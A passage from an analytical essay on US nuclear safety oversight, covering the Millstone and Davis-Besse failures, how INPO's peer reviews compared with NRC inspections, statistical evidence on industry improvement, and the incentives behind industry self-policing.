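Other utilities helped with the recovery. Virginia Power lent a team to run the Unit 2 work, and Carolina Power & Light was to lead on Unit 1. PECO Energy, which had run Peach Bottom badly under its old name, took Unit 3. Marty Bowling, the Virginia Power executive in charge of Unit 2, told Nuclear Engineering International that the root cause was "ineffective leadership". Unit 3 restarted in 1998 and Unit 2 in 1999. Northeast decided Unit 1 was not worth the expense and retired it. By then the company had replaced almost all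 its nuclear managers. It later auctioned its power plants, and Dominion, a Virginia company, took over Millstone.

### How much cost-cutting explains

Cost-cutting cannot have started the practice that Galatis exposed, because in 1974 crews were already moving fuel early, a decade before the low-cost strategy and long before anyone expected competition in electricity. The plan to cut a third of the workforce cannot explain the earlier problems either, since most of those cuts had not yet happened in 1996.

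The strategy better explains why the company did not fix its problems. MacAvoy and Rosenthal think management had most reason to ignore the risk between 1992 and 1996, when Northeast hired a series of consultants but left the pool's cooling system unchanged. The NRC described slow and incomplete responses to known problems, which would fit a company trying to avoid spending money. They would also fit a company with arrogant managers, as the internal reports described them, and the two explanations are hard to separate. A reviewer quoted by MacAvoy and Rosenthal's publisher concluded that shareholders are in danger when an industry's structure changes but the way it pays executives does not.

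In April 1996 Jackson warned that competition might push other utilities to cut spending so much that it compromised safety, a remark the Project on Government Oversight published that year. One company's experience cannot show whether she was right about the industry, but economists have since looked for the effect in data from many plants.

### What INPO had reported

In late 1993, Critical Mass released reports that included INPO's 1992 evaluation of Millstone. INPO confirmed that the evaluation was genuine when it wrote to the NRC that somebody had obtained it surreptitiously, and it waived its copyright so that the NRC could answer questions from Congress.

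Joseph Lieberman, a senator from Connecticut, raised the questions in a letter of December 1993 that compared INPO's findings with the NRC's. INPO's evaluators had seen a senior operator at Unit 3 reading a newspaper while the reactor was changing operating states. Someone from outside the operations department had entered the control room and used the plant computer to look up a restaurant menu. For roughly the same period, the NRC had rated the professionalism of Unit 3's operators "very good". INPO also found that Millstone's releases of liquid radioactive waste had been among the highest in the industry for six years, but the NRC had called the programme for controlling them "highly effective".

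Selin, the NRC's chairman, gave much the same answer as the agency's spokesman, that INPO looks for more than the rules require. That is a fair answer on the waste, since a plant can stay within the legal limits and still release more than its peers. It does not explain the newspaper, because the NRC's own inspection manual, which Selin enclosed, required inspectors to make sure that control rooms were free of reading material unrelated to work. It also instructed them not to ask a company for its INPO rating. Selin promised Lieberman a full comparison of the two sets of findings within about three weeks.

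INPO had therefore noticed slack conduct that the NRC missed or thought unimportant. Lieberman quoted only a few of the report's findings, and none of those concerns the fuel pool or the treatment of employees who complained, although the report is dated October 1992, four months after Galatis's first memo. The other findings may have covered these problems. Both would have been hard to spot on a two-week visit, because nobody had done the calculation that would have revealed the first and employees were afraid to talk about the second. In a company survey reported in 1996, 38 percent of respondents did not trust their managers enough to raise concerns willingly.

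INPO's dealings with Northeast's leaders remain confidential, so it is not publicly known what rating Millstone received, how hard INPO pressed Fox, or whether it ever approached the directors. The closest evidence is the NRC's 1997 letter, in which the agency's inspectors found that the company's own audits and "third party reviews" were generally good at identifying weaknesses but that management was slow to act on them. The NRC's manual counts INPO as a third party, but the letter does not name INPO. Any action Fox and the board took on INPO's advice was not enough to keep the plants running.

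INPO takes bad news to a company's chief executive, but Millstone's chief executive had already heard much of it from his own staff in 1991. Galatis put the evidence in a public petition, which INPO had promised its members not to do. This took him more than three years, at a company the NRC had fined for punishing employees who raised safety concerns. The NRC had the power to act on what he told it, but GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1997) concluded that the agency had relied heavily on operators' promises to improve and had been slow to use its watch list. Afterwards the NRC (1997) began requiring its inspectors to compare what plants do with what their safety reports say, a check Galatis had made by accident while ordering a part.

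## Davis-Besse, 2002: corrosion that every reviewer missed

In early March 2002 a crew at Davis-Besse was repairing a cracked tube in the reactor's lid. When the workers withdrew their machine, the tube tipped sideways. More than six inches of steel should have held it still, but acid had eaten the steel away. Eighteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, operators at this Ohio plant had faced the same kind of stuck valve. By 2002 the plant had a reputation for running well. The corrosion had gone on for years, and company auditors, NRC inspectors and outside reviewers had all missed it.

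### A hole in the reactor's lid

The vessel head is the removable lid of a pressurised water reactor. At Davis-Besse it was 6.63 inches of carbon steel with a thin stainless steel lining. About 69 tubes, called nozzles, pass through a head of this type, and the control rods move in and out through them. The nozzles are made of a nickel alloy that resists ordinary corrosion but can crack after years in hot, pressurised water.

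That water contains boric acid because boron absorbs neutrons, which helps control fission. When the water leaks through a crack, it flashes to steam and leaves the acid behind. Dry boric acid does little harm to steel, but wet solutions can corrode it quickly. NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*, the main account of the event, cites tests in which such solutions corroded steel at about 4 inches a year. Leaks too small for the plant's instruments to measure could cause this corrosion.

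The worst leak at Davis-Besse came through a long crack in nozzle 3. It dissolved a cavity all the way through the steel, covering 20 to 30 square inches, which GAO compared in size to a pineapple. Only the lining was left, about three-eighths of an inch thick according to NRC's *2002 Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation Knowledge Management Digest* (2014). The lining was designed to resist corrosion, not to hold pressure. The water behind it was at about 2,150 pounds per square inch, which pushed on the exposed area with a force of 20 to 30 tons.

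If the lining had torn, water would have poured out of the top of the vessel. An NRC spokesman told Ideastream Public Media (2002) that the emergency systems could have kept the core cool, though he said this would have been a significant challenge for them. David Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a frequent critic of the NRC, replied that the agency's own research showed such systems would fail at 82 percent of American plants. The spokesman's assurance looked too confident by 2003, when the NRC found faults in Davis-Besse's emergency cooling that would have made an accident worse and placed them in its second most severe category, according to Public Citizen's *NRC Issues Second-Most Severe Finding for Safety Violation to FirstEnergy* (2003).

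NRC analysts later estimated that the plant's condition in the year before the shutdown had about a 6 in 1,000 chance of leading to core damage. Core damage required the lining to give way and the emergency systems then to fail, so a loss of coolant alone was more likely. NBC News' *2002 Ohio nuclear scare ranked as serious* compares this estimate with 9 in 1,000 for a 1981 fault at the Brunswick plant in North Carolina and 70 in 1,000 for Davis-Besse's own loss of feedwater in 1985.

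Nobody knows exactly how long the lining would have lasted. Regulators said the lining could have withstood more than normal pressure and the plant could have run safely for months longer, according to Electricity Forum's *Possible Ohio nuclear disaster could've been worst in U.S. history, paper reports*.

### Ten years of signs

The industry had already considered this kind of damage. In 1991 a nozzle cracked at Bugey in France, and in 1993 the owners of Babcock and Wilcox reactors sent the NRC a joint safety analysis. They expected a crack to take at least six years to get through a nozzle. The leak would then deposit a lot of acid on the head, and the head could corrode for another six years before it fell below the engineering code's safety margin. They expected staff to see the deposits long before that, and the NRC agreed. The analysis assumed that every plant would fix other leaks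 above the head and clean it at each refuelling, but neither the owners' group nor the NRC checked that they did. Most of the Davis-Besse engineers and managers whom the NRC task force interviewed knew little about the analysis.

The head was also hard to inspect because a tall steel structure surrounded it. Workers could see it only by pushing a camera through small drain openings at the base of the structure. In 1990 the plant's staff proposed cutting larger openings. The company cancelled the job in 1992, revived it in 1994 and then put it off at least 11 times, mainly because of the cost.

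During the 1996 refuelling, the camera showed acid on the head, some of it rust-coloured. An engineer recorded that he could inspect only 50 to 60 percent of the surface and that some acid remained after cleaning. The company closed his report nearly three years later, partly because it assumed that dry acid would do no damage.

In 1998 there was more boric acid, and more of it was red or brown. That year a leak also corroded the nuts on a valve near the pressurizer, completely dissolving one of the eight and removing 93 percent of the metal from another. The NRC cited the company for a violation, and the company gave staff an hour of training, with a test, that taught them red-brown acid means corroding steel. Some of the people who later cleaned the head never took the course, and some who took it did not absorb the point. In May 2001 a Davis-Besse engineer presented the lessons of the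 valve at an industry workshop, with a last slide that read "May your boric acid always be white!"

Meanwhile, acid was drifting through the containment building. Between November 1998 and May 2001, workers went in 28 times to wash it off the air coolers, mostly while the reactor was running. It also clogged filters on the radiation monitors, which detect leaks. Staff had changed these filters monthly, but now sometimes changed them daily. In 1999 a laboratory found rust on the filters and thought it had probably come from a very small steam leak. The company set up large air filters, moved the monitors' sampling points to places where they clogged less, and persuaded the NRC to relax the rule on how many monitors had to work. It blamed the leak on other equipment, but the rust kept appearing after it repaired that equipment.

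By the next refuelling, in spring 2000, about 15 gallons of red-brown acid had flowed out of the drain openings. On the videotape, people inspecting the head talk about "mountains" of boron. Workers washed the head with hot water, but after one day somebody removed the washing equipment without asking the engineer in charge. The head went back on the reactor on schedule, with acid still caked around the centre. Somebody raised a concern about the cleaning with the company's ombudsman, who apparently never processed it.

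### The inspection the NRC let the company postpone

In the spring of 2001, operators at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found nozzle cracks that ran around the tube instead of along it, which can eventually cut a nozzle loose. The NRC asked the owners of the most susceptible reactors to inspect their nozzles by 31 December. Davis-Besse was one of 14 plants due for inspection that autumn, according to CBS News. By the end of November, operators had found cracks at every Babcock and Wilcox reactor except Davis-Besse.

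FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until the plant's refuelling in spring 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant at the end of December. The company then sent more information, and the NRC let the plant run until 16 February if the company took extra precautions. NIRS, an anti-nuclear group, complained that the agency had overruled its own staff.

FirstEnergy said it was waiting in order to limit workers' radiation dose. The NRC's inspector general concluded in December 2002 that the agency had acted largely to spare the company the cost of an early shutdown. He also thought the NRC had in practice begun to demand absolute proof of danger before it would close a plant. In 2004 GAO reported that the agency's risk estimate was flawed and too low, yet still above the level the NRC normally accepted. The NRC (2004) objected that GAO's draft was not balanced.

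The NRC had some excuse, because FirstEnergy had misled it. The company admitted in 2006 that the government could prove FirstEnergy employees had knowingly made false statements to win the delay. But the NRC also knew that all the similar reactors had cracks.

The postponement was embarrassing, but it probably enlarged the hole only slightly. Even at 4 inches a year, the acid would have removed only about half an inch of steel between 31 December and 16 February. The earlier failures caused a much longer delay. The task force thought the company should have found the corrosion by spring 2000 at the latest.

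### What the reviewers saw

The NRC's senior resident inspector knew about the acid on the head in 2000 but did not look into it or tell his supervisor. He had reviewed the company's acid control programme favourably the year before, after the corroded valve, and trusted it to deal with the problem. His supervisor noted the clogged coolers and filters in a logbook many times over three years. According to the NRC task force, the resident inspectors had most, if not all, of the facts they needed by then to work out that the nozzles were leaking. But the agency regarded Davis-Besse as a "good performer" and focused on plants it thought were worse.

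The company's own auditors also missed the corrosion. Their report on the 2000 refuelling praised the engineers' "noteworthy persistence" in cleaning the head. The auditors had relied on paperwork and had not looked at the head, the cleaning or the videotapes. That same year the company disbanded a group of safety engineers it had set up after the 1985 accident and gave their work to the auditors' department.

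INPO's part is harder to establish because its evaluations and ratings from the years of the corrosion are confidential. Selin discussed a leaked INPO evaluation of the plant with critics in *Review of NRC Activities in Response to Public Citizen's Comparison*, but it is from the early 1990s, too early to help. On its usual schedule, INPO would have evaluated the plant at least twice between 1996 and 2002, and whatever it reported did not lead anyone to the hole. The task force wrote that some third-party reviewers, whom it did not name in that passage, had noted the long history of leaks and the corroded valve but had not connected these symptoms. The description would fit INPO, which would mean that INPO knew about the leaks but missed the pattern.

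### Why visiting peers could miss it

Reviewers missed the corrosion partly because they could not see the reactor head. It sits inside the containment under insulation, and staff can examine it only when the reactor is shut down, so a team that came for two weeks while the plant was running could not have spotted the acid there. The team could have noticed the coolers and filters, though. Cleaning the coolers was among the jobs that exposed workers to the most radiation, and staff scheduled other tasks around it. But they had done it so often that it had become ordinary maintenance, and a visitor who saw a crew do it competently might not have asked why it was necessary.

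The plant's output also made it look healthy. Thomas Murley, a former head of reactor regulation at the NRC, said at a meeting recorded in NRC's *Proceedings of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Safety Culture Workshop* (2003) that he thought a high capacity factor could mask the problems of ageing equipment for a time. He also warned that the usual statistics, such as scrams and forced shutdowns, are lagging indicators that get worse only when a plant is well into its decline. INPO collects the same kind of statistics. Deferring a repair improves them at first, because the refuelling outage ends sooner and the plant makes more electricity.

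Between 1991 and 2001, Davis-Besse saved money by cutting its engineering budget by almost 60 percent after inflation and reducing its number of engineers from 218 to 123. In the slides *Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station*, FirstEnergy's own investigators blamed a focus on production set by management and a habit of doing the minimum that the rules required. Peer reviewers under the same pressure to finish refuelling quickly may have been inclined to admire the results.

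The last explanation is that the reviewers believed what the plant's staff believed. "Metals crack, boric acid is corrosive," an NRC official said at a public meeting on the company's failures, pointing out that neither idea was new. But people wrongly thought that acid on a hot head would stay dry and harmless, and that a leak would be noticed in time. The industry's own experts had told them so, and the NRC had endorsed this view. An experienced engineer from another plant would probably have arrived with the same idea. FirstEnergy's staff also expected cracks to appear at other plants first, since theirs was relatively new. Nuclear Engineering International reported the NRC's reply that their attitude had been that it "can't happen".

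The shared mistaken belief does not fully explain the hole at Davis-Besse, because the other plants held it too and did not get holes. Their answers to the NRC's inquiries after the discovery were much better, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Davis-Besse was worse because it left acid on the head for years. But the shared belief helps explain why outsiders who heard about the acid were not alarmed.

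It also explains why so many layers of review added so little. The company's auditors relied on the engineers' paperwork, the resident inspector on the company's programme, the NRC on the owners' analysis, and the owners on each member to clean its reactor head, while almost nobody checked the steel itself. INPO's method of sending experienced people to watch work being done works well for catching sloppy habits, but it is less effective against an error that experienced people share.

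Blandford and May (2012) describe another limit on learning from peers in *Lessons Learned from “Lessons Learned”*, a study of nuclear accidents and near-accidents. Plants more readily adopted lessons that improved their efficiency than lessons that cost money now to avoid an uncertain disaster. Davis-Besse fit this pattern when it postponed its access openings for a decade.

### Penalties and the turn to safety culture

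Davis-Besse stayed shut for two years. In 2005 the NRC fined FirstEnergy $5.45 million, more than twice the previous record, which it had proposed for Millstone. The next year the company agreed to pay $28 million in penalties, restitution and community projects so that prosecutors would defer criminal charges against it. Juries convicted two of its employees, David Geisen and Andrew Siemaszko, of concealing facts from the NRC and making false statements. Each received three years' probation and a small fine. A jury acquitted a third man, Rodney Cook.

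The NRC also ordered owners of susceptible reactors to inspect the bare metal of the head and look for cracks before they leaked. It made Davis-Besse hire outside assessors every year for five years. Before the restart, the company had commissioned Performance, Safety, and Health Associates' *Safety Culture Evaluation of the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station* (2003), a study of attitudes at the plant.

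People disagreed about whether the government should regulate such attitudes. At the 2003 workshop, Charles Dugger of the Nuclear Energy Institute argued that safety culture needed no new rules, saying that nobody could measure it objectively and that a rule might become a minimum standard. The NRC later had its inspectors look for signs of a weak safety culture, but the industry gave INPO the job of defining a good one.

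In November 2002 INPO sent its members a report on the corrosion, with recommendations they had to act on. Members had to discuss the case with their managers, assess their own respect for nuclear safety, and list any abnormal conditions at their plants that nobody could readily explain. In 2004 INPO published *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture*. Two of its eight principles are that everyone is personally responsible for safety and that staff should cultivate a questioning attitude. INPO later rewrote the principles as ten traits, which largely match the NRC's own list.

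The list of unexplained conditions is the most promising of these measures because it does not depend on reviewers having the right theory. At Davis-Besse it would have included the rust on the filters, whatever anyone thought about dry acid. The principles are harder to use because few managers would deny having a questioning attitude, so an evaluator has to judge from interviews and observation whether they do.

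In 2010 Davis-Besse's nozzles cracked again, this time in the replacement head. Workers found the cracks before they could cause similar damage, during an inspection that the NRC had made compulsory after 2002.

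## What the record shows about INPO's effect on safety

Peach Bottom, Millstone and Davis-Besse are well known because they went badly wrong, so they are a poor guide to how other plants were doing. Most published measures of the industry's performance have improved a great deal since 1980. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement INPO caused, because the NRC, plant owners and the electricity market were changing at the same time.

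### What improved

The longest public series is the capacity factor, which is the electricity that all US reactors produced in a year divided by what they would have produced at full power all year. Taylor and Wolak take their figures from the federal Energy Information Administration. In the early 1970s American reactors produced less than half of their maximum, and by 2010 they produced almost 91 percent. In its chapter of the NRC report, INPO gives a median "capability factor" above 93 percent at the end of 2024. That measure counts what a plant was able to produce, whether or not the grid needed it, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the industry has clearly kept its gains.

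Scrams are a more direct measure of safety than capacity factor, which mainly measures productivity. The NRC's *Operating Reactor Scram Trending* covers both automatic scrams and those that operators start, but the public database begins only in 2011. INPO counts scrams per 7,000 hours of operation, a little under ten months, and reports that the industry had two consecutive years of record lows before the rise in late 2023.

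The best evidence for the years around the accident is *Learning by Accident* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996), which tracked 47 reactors. It found that the average run between shutdowns, planned or unplanned, rose from 26 days in 1976–79 to 33 days in 1980–85 and 53 days in 1986–91. More than 70 percent of the unplanned shutdowns began with a scram. A scram at high power is both a symptom and a cause of trouble, because it puts extreme mechanical and thermal loads on the plant and gives the safety systems another chance to fail.

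INPO says that collective radiation dose, the total that all the workers at a plant receive, was steady and near its all-time low at the end of 2024. It says the same of the rate of industrial accidents, but its summary gives no figures for either. Much of the dose comes from refuelling and repairs, so a plant that breaks down less also exposes its workers to less radiation.

The record on serious events is more mixed. The NRC used "significant events" as one of its performance indicators, alongside scrams, safety system failures and radiation exposure. Its staff chose the events by screening reports for problems such as degraded safety equipment, so the count depended partly on their judgement. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The NRC and Nuclear Power Plant Safety in 2011* (2012) describes 15 special inspections that the NRC reported in 2011, after what the group calls near-misses. The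 causes it names include owners tolerating safety problems they knew about. INPO has its own category, "consequential events", which it wants to halve from their 2021 level, but it admits that this is proving difficult.

### Two reformers at once

Within months of INPO's opening, the NRC adopted its own Action Plan, which required better control rooms and more training. The agency also expanded its resident inspector programme, demanded more detailed reports of abnormal events and, in the late 1980s, kept several badly run plants shut for years. The industry had 12 full-scale control room simulators in 1979 and 71 by 1988. Training staff grew eightfold in a decade, while the number of operating plants rose by two-thirds. INPO and the NRC were both pressing for more training, and nobody can say how many of the simulators utilities would have bought under pressure from only one of them.

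David and colleagues examined whether the reforms as a whole had worked. They studied reactors that had been running since before 1976, which gave them several years of performance before the accident. They analysed 5,349 separate runs and estimated the risk, at each moment of a run, that an unplanned shutdown would end it. Annual shutdown counts would have been misleading because a reactor that is already shut cannot scram, and these reactors were out of service more after the accident. They adjusted for the time since the last refuelling and the length of the previous shutdown, since reactors tend to be less reliable after long repairs.

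The average risk of an unexpected shutdown was 20 percent lower in 1980–85, and almost 50 percent lower in 1986–91, than in 1976–79. Most of the gain came from the worst performers. Twelve of the 15 reactors with the highest risk before the accident improved by a statistically significant amount, compared with three of the 15 with the lowest risk. The highest risk at any reactor fell from 2.1 times the original average to 1.2 times, though the worst reactor was still more than eight times as likely to shut down unexpectedly as the best.

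These results count against some of the rival explanations. The reactors in this sample improved fastest in their second decade, when reforms that had taken years to carry out were taking effect. Reactors usually get more reliable as their staff fix early faults and gain experience, but earlier studies had found that this progress slows sharply after about ten years. The closure of poor plants cannot explain most of the improvement, because the researchers compared the same reactors over time. If luck were the explanation, the unusually good reactors should have got worse as the unusually bad ones got better, but on the whole the good ones stayed much the same.

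The remaining explanation is the combined work of the NRC and INPO. Both explicitly aimed to reduce scrams and concentrated on weak plants, so the pattern is consistent with the work of either. The researchers say they cannot determine how much of the improvement the reforms caused, and they do not try to separate the effects of the two bodies.

The measure also misses some safety problems. The reactor with the lowest measured risk before the accident was the undamaged one at Three Mile Island, which had the same valve flaw as its neighbour. Both Millstone reactors in the sample improved significantly by 1991, when crews at one of them were still moving fuel too early. Neither reactor at Peach Bottom, where the trouble was in the control room, improved significantly. Having fewer unplanned shutdowns is good for safety, but a badly managed plant can also have few of them.

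### Evidence that the NRC mattered separately

In 1988 the NRC began requiring owners to search their plants systematically for ways an accident could happen. Most used probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates what could go wrong, how likely it is and how bad the result would be. *Managing Safety‐Related Disruptions* (Blanco, Caro and Corbett, 2019) studied this practice using more than 25,000 reports of safety-related events from 1985 to 1998. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *What Delivers a 20-to-1 ROI in the Energy Business?*, the average number of monthly events fell by 12 percent after plants adopted the method. Repeat problems, such as the same equipment failing again, fell from 4.5 percent of events to 1.8 percent.

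The drop was larger, 27 percent, at plants that adopted the method before the NRC required it. These plants volunteered and may have been better run to begin with. The researchers suggest that the benefits may take years to appear, or that the early adopters' improvements had already spread through the industry by the time the others started. If the improvements did spread, INPO is an obvious way it could have happened, and the data may not show all of its effect. The study did not test this, and INPO was evaluating all the plants throughout.

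*Uranium Triangle* (2022) reports that reactors whose operating licences took longer to review later had fewer reportable safety events, even after allowing for many other differences. This is a different kind of evidence for the regulator's influence, but it is a correlation, and long reviews may have coincided with something else that made reactors safer. INPO is not an obvious explanation for the difference, because it evaluated quickly and slowly licensed reactors alike.

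The NRC also kept adding rules, including one that required owners to monitor how well their maintenance was working (Miller 2019, *Maintaining the Atom*). The agency proposed the rule in November 1988 and issued it in July 1991, so it may have contributed to the gains of the 1990s. INPO was pressing plants about maintenance in the same years.

### Closures, mergers and profits

Industry averages also improve when bad plants close. Cooper (2012), in *Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Economics, Fukushima Reignites the Never-Ending Debate*, examined reactors that closed early and found that economics was most often the direct cause, but that a safety problem most often prompted the owner to reconsider the economics. These closures would have removed some of the weaker reactors from later statistics, including the figures INPO cites for 2024.

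The remaining plants changed hands. Taylor and Wolak count 45 nuclear operators in 1995 and 25 by the time of their 2012 paper. A large operator can apply the procedures of its best plant to all the others, and Exelon, the largest, marketed its way of running reactors to other owners. David and colleagues found some evidence that the operating company affects how reactors perform. At ten of the 11 sites in their sample with more than one reactor, the reactors performed similarly, although most of them were also similar in age and design. The exception was Millstone, where the reactors came from different manufacturers.

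Owners also had more to gain from running without interruption. Under a 1988 agreement, California's regulators let the owner of the Diablo Canyon plant sell its power at a fixed price well above its running costs, so every extra hour of operation was profitable. Many reactors later began selling into wholesale markets. Taylor and Wolak put a reactor's running cost at about $15 a megawatt-hour and typical market prices at $50 to $60. In the summer of 2011 the Texas price reached $3,000. Taylor and Wolak worried that such prices might tempt an owner to keep running a reactor that should be shut down.

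Devanney, a blogger who thinks INPO is a much better regulator than the NRC, attributes much of the 1980s rise in capacity factors to demand catching up with an oversupply of power plants, and much of the rest to INPO. He gives no data for either. Demand probably mattered less than he suggests. Taylor and Wolak point out that reactors are so cheap to run once built that they almost always operate when available.

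Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, studied how safety changed after states opened their electricity markets and regulated utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent power companies. The study used difference-in-differences, comparing the change in safety at the sold reactors with the change over the same period at unsold reactors. This removes the influence of anything that affected both groups equally. Generation rose after the sales and safety also improved, contrary to what critics of deregulation had feared. A summary published by LSE (2014) lists fewer unplanned power changes, fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions and lower radiation exposure for workers, but describes the estimates as noisy because unsafe events are rare.

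The result may be fragile. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated the analysis for emergency shutdowns after correcting what they considered errors in the data and method. They found a much smaller effect, and it was not statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009 or used only earlier years. Hausman published a reply. Even on Lei and Tsai's figures, the sales do not seem to have made reactors less safe. That is some reassurance after Millstone, though the cost-cutting there came earlier and neither analysis covers it.

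Neither analysis can measure INPO's contribution, because INPO evaluated the sold and unsold reactors by the same criteria. Comparing the two groups cancels out INPO's effect along with everything else they shared.

### Studies of INPO itself

In April 2026 Camacho cited 1998 research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that, by his account, showed INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at maximum output. The description fits a master's thesis in nuclear engineering and technology policy, *The impact of INPO on plant performance and operations* (Khan, 1998). Khan built a computer model of how information flows between INPO and the plants and connected it to an existing model of a utility.

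Camacho's thesis is the only one of these studies that isolates INPO, and it does so in a simulation. A modeller can change INPO's role and see what happens to the simulated utility, which nobody can do with a real one. But the result depends on how strongly the modeller assumes that a plant learns from what INPO sends it. The thesis is useful for thinking through how INPO might improve a plant, but it does not measure whether INPO did, and Camacho's wording makes it sound more like a finding about the real industry than it is.

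Taylor and Wolak compare nuclear power with banking. They argue that nuclear power has regulated the risk of catastrophe better, and they call INPO "a major factor" in the improvement since 1979. They support this mainly with Rees's account, Ellis's testimony and the rise in the industry's averages. They do not estimate how those averages would have changed without INPO. The comparison with banking cannot provide that estimate because, as they acknowledge, the two industries also differ in competition, price regulation and how easily outsiders can monitor risk. They suggest a financial version of INPO only as a subject for further research.

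INPO's own accounts contain more suggestive evidence. INPO began generator review visits in 2004, then suspended them once generators became more reliable and moved the staff to other problems. In 2016 it resumed close monitoring of generators because reliability problems had increased. That year it also noticed more errors in basic control room skills. It made more than 20 visits to the plants responsible over the next two years and reports a lasting improvement.

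INPO is probably having an effect if problems shrink when it pays attention and return when it stops. However, INPO steps in when a trend looks bad, and bad trends often improve without help. The generator problems also came back some years after the visits had stopped, and in specific support systems, so the second episode may have had little to do with the first. A better test would compare the plants INPO visited with similar plants it did not.

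### Why there is no clean test

Every American nuclear operator has belonged to INPO since the end of 1980, so there are no nonmembers to compare with members. A researcher can compare safety before and after INPO began, but the later years also include the NRC's reforms. The study of risk assessment had an advantage because plants adopted that method at different times.

Meltdowns are too rare for the accident record to settle whether INPO made reactors safer. About a hundred reactors have run in the United States for some 45 years since Three Mile Island, or roughly 4,500 reactor-years, without another meltdown. If the true risk had been one meltdown in every 3,000 reactor-years, the chance of seeing none over that time would still have been about 22 percent. If INPO had cut that risk tenfold, to one in 30,000, the chance would have been about 86 percent. The record fits the lower risk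 better but is far from ruling out the higher one. It does make a risk as high as one in 1,000 very unlikely, whether or not INPO deserves the credit.

Researchers therefore have to use smaller events, which are common enough to count but only loosely related to the accidents that matter. Some of these counts also depend on what staff report and how regulators classify it.

INPO's secrecy rules out the most promising alternative, which is to compare plants that INPO evaluated at different times. INPO has graded plants since the 1980s, and with the ratings and visit dates, economists could check whether a plant with a poor grade improved faster than a similar plant that INPO had not yet visited. They would have to allow for INPO's habit of visiting weak plants sooner, and for any NRC pressure on the same plants. They could also check whether plants rated 3 later had more trouble than plants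 rated 2, which would at least show that the grades mean something. INPO has this data but does not release it, and the few leaked reports cover too short a period to replace it.

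## Why shared fate is said to make self-policing work

Rees thought the accident had convinced utility executives that a disaster at any plant would badly damage every company that owned one, so each had a stake in how the others ran their reactors. This mutual hostage condition, which gave his book *Hostages of Each Other* its title, is the usual explanation for why the utilities agreed to inspect and embarrass one another. The histories of the troubled plants are detailed enough to test this explanation.

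### Six conditions

A company that would suffer from its neighbour's accident does not necessarily police the neighbour. It might sell its reactors, persuade the public that it is more careful, or try to take the neighbour's customers. The argument therefore needs six things to be true at once:

1. One firm's accident badly harms all the others.
2. Firms cannot leave the industry or set themselves apart in the public's eyes.
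3. They do not win customers from one another.
4. They can see one another's conduct.
5. They have a sanction that hurts.
6. A government regulator stands behind them.

In 2015, Ellis named several of the same factors when he explained why other industries had not managed to copy INPO. He said nuclear utilities had been through a single transforming event, competed little because they were regional, used essentially identical technology and had no trade secrets to protect.

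The accident at Three Mile Island harmed the whole industry. According to Reason's *Who Caused Three Mile Island?*, government agencies closed nearly two dozen other plants or delayed their opening. The later cases at Peach Bottom, Millstone and Davis-Besse are weaker examples of shared fate, because the owner bore most of the cost and other operators mainly got extra work, such as the reactor head inspections that the NRC ordered after 2002. Some companies may even have gained by selling Northeast the replacement power it was buying at $500,000 a day. Operators therefore had much stronger reasons to worry about a meltdown elsewhere than about a badly run plant that the NRC would probably close before an accident.

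Leaving the industry was difficult, because a reactor can't be moved and selling it only passes the shared risk to the buyer. Companies could set themselves apart more easily than Ellis's description suggests. In 1979 the NRC closed the other Babcock and Wilcox reactors and left most of the rest running, so the owner of a Westinghouse reactor was a little less exposed to another company's accident than the owner of a reactor like the one that had melted. INPO's confidentiality makes it harder for companies to set themselves apart, because the public can't see which are rated 1 and which are rated 4.

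The lack of competition for customers helps explain why utilities lent one another executives and recovery teams. But the help continued after electricity markets opened. In 2006, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*, trouble controlling the nuclear reaction forced Entergy's River Bend plant to cut power and shut down several times. One of its operators contacted Ed McVey, an Exelon engineer he had met on an industry committee. The two companies were competitors, but McVey spent a week at River Bend with his managers' full support. Exelon may have lost little by helping, because a reactor can sell nearly all its output at the market price, however well its neighbours run. Whether a firm helps another may depend on whether it loses by doing so. When Ellis discussed a financial version of INPO at the Hoover Institution, the group listed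 competition and trade secrets among the obstacles.

Nuclear utilities could see little of one another's conduct until INPO began peer evaluations. Even then, as far as outsiders know, its evaluators noticed slack habits at Peach Bottom and Millstone but missed the sleeping control room operators at Peach Bottom, the fuel pool problem at Millstone and the corrosion at Davis-Besse.

The sanction was the weakest part of the system at Peach Bottom, where Everett withstood three years of bad grades and letters. At other plants, milder pressures may have been enough. A reader of Devanney's blog, apparently a former plant employee, commented that his colleagues went out of their way to please INPO but would fight the NRC when they thought they were right. That is one anonymous recollection, but it fits what INPO's founders hoped for.

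### Fifty firms and one laggard

A hypothetical industry of 50 firms, one of which lags on safety, illustrates the incentives. Extra care, such as better training and faster repairs, would cost the lagging firm $20 million a year and cut its yearly chance of an accident by half a percentage point. An accident at that firm would cost it $2 billion and each of the other 49 firms $500 million.

The laggard's expected saving is the reduction in probability multiplied by the cost, 0.005 × $2 billion, or $10 million a year. The care costs $20 million, so the laggard declines. Each of the other 49 firms would save 0.005 × $500 million, or $2.5 million a year, for a total of $122.5 million. The care is therefore worth $132.5 million to the whole industry and costs $20 million.

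The others therefore have a good reason to press the laggard, and they do not have to make it bear the whole $122.5 million. It is only $10 million a year short of choosing care on its own, so any penalty worth more than that will change its decision. The gap of about $400,000 a year between the best and worst liability premiums would be far too small. They could also pay the laggard $10 million a year to take care, but then other firms would learn that neglect earns a subsidy.

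No firm would press the laggard to reform on its own if doing so cost more than the $2.5 million it stood to gain. A joint inspectorate solves that problem by sharing the cost. A budget of $50 million a year would cost each firm $1 million, and if the inspectorate reformed even this one laggard, each of the other firms would come out $1.5 million ahead.

The result depends on the numbers, as a few changes show. Each row changes one assumption and keeps the rest.

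| Change to the example | Laggard's yearly saving | Other firms' yearly saving, combined | Is the care worth $20 million to the industry? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10 million | $122.5 million | Yes |
| The laggard has only $1 billion to lose | $5 million | $122.5 million | Yes |
| Care cuts the chance by 0.05 of a point, not 0.5 | $1 million | $12.25 million | No |
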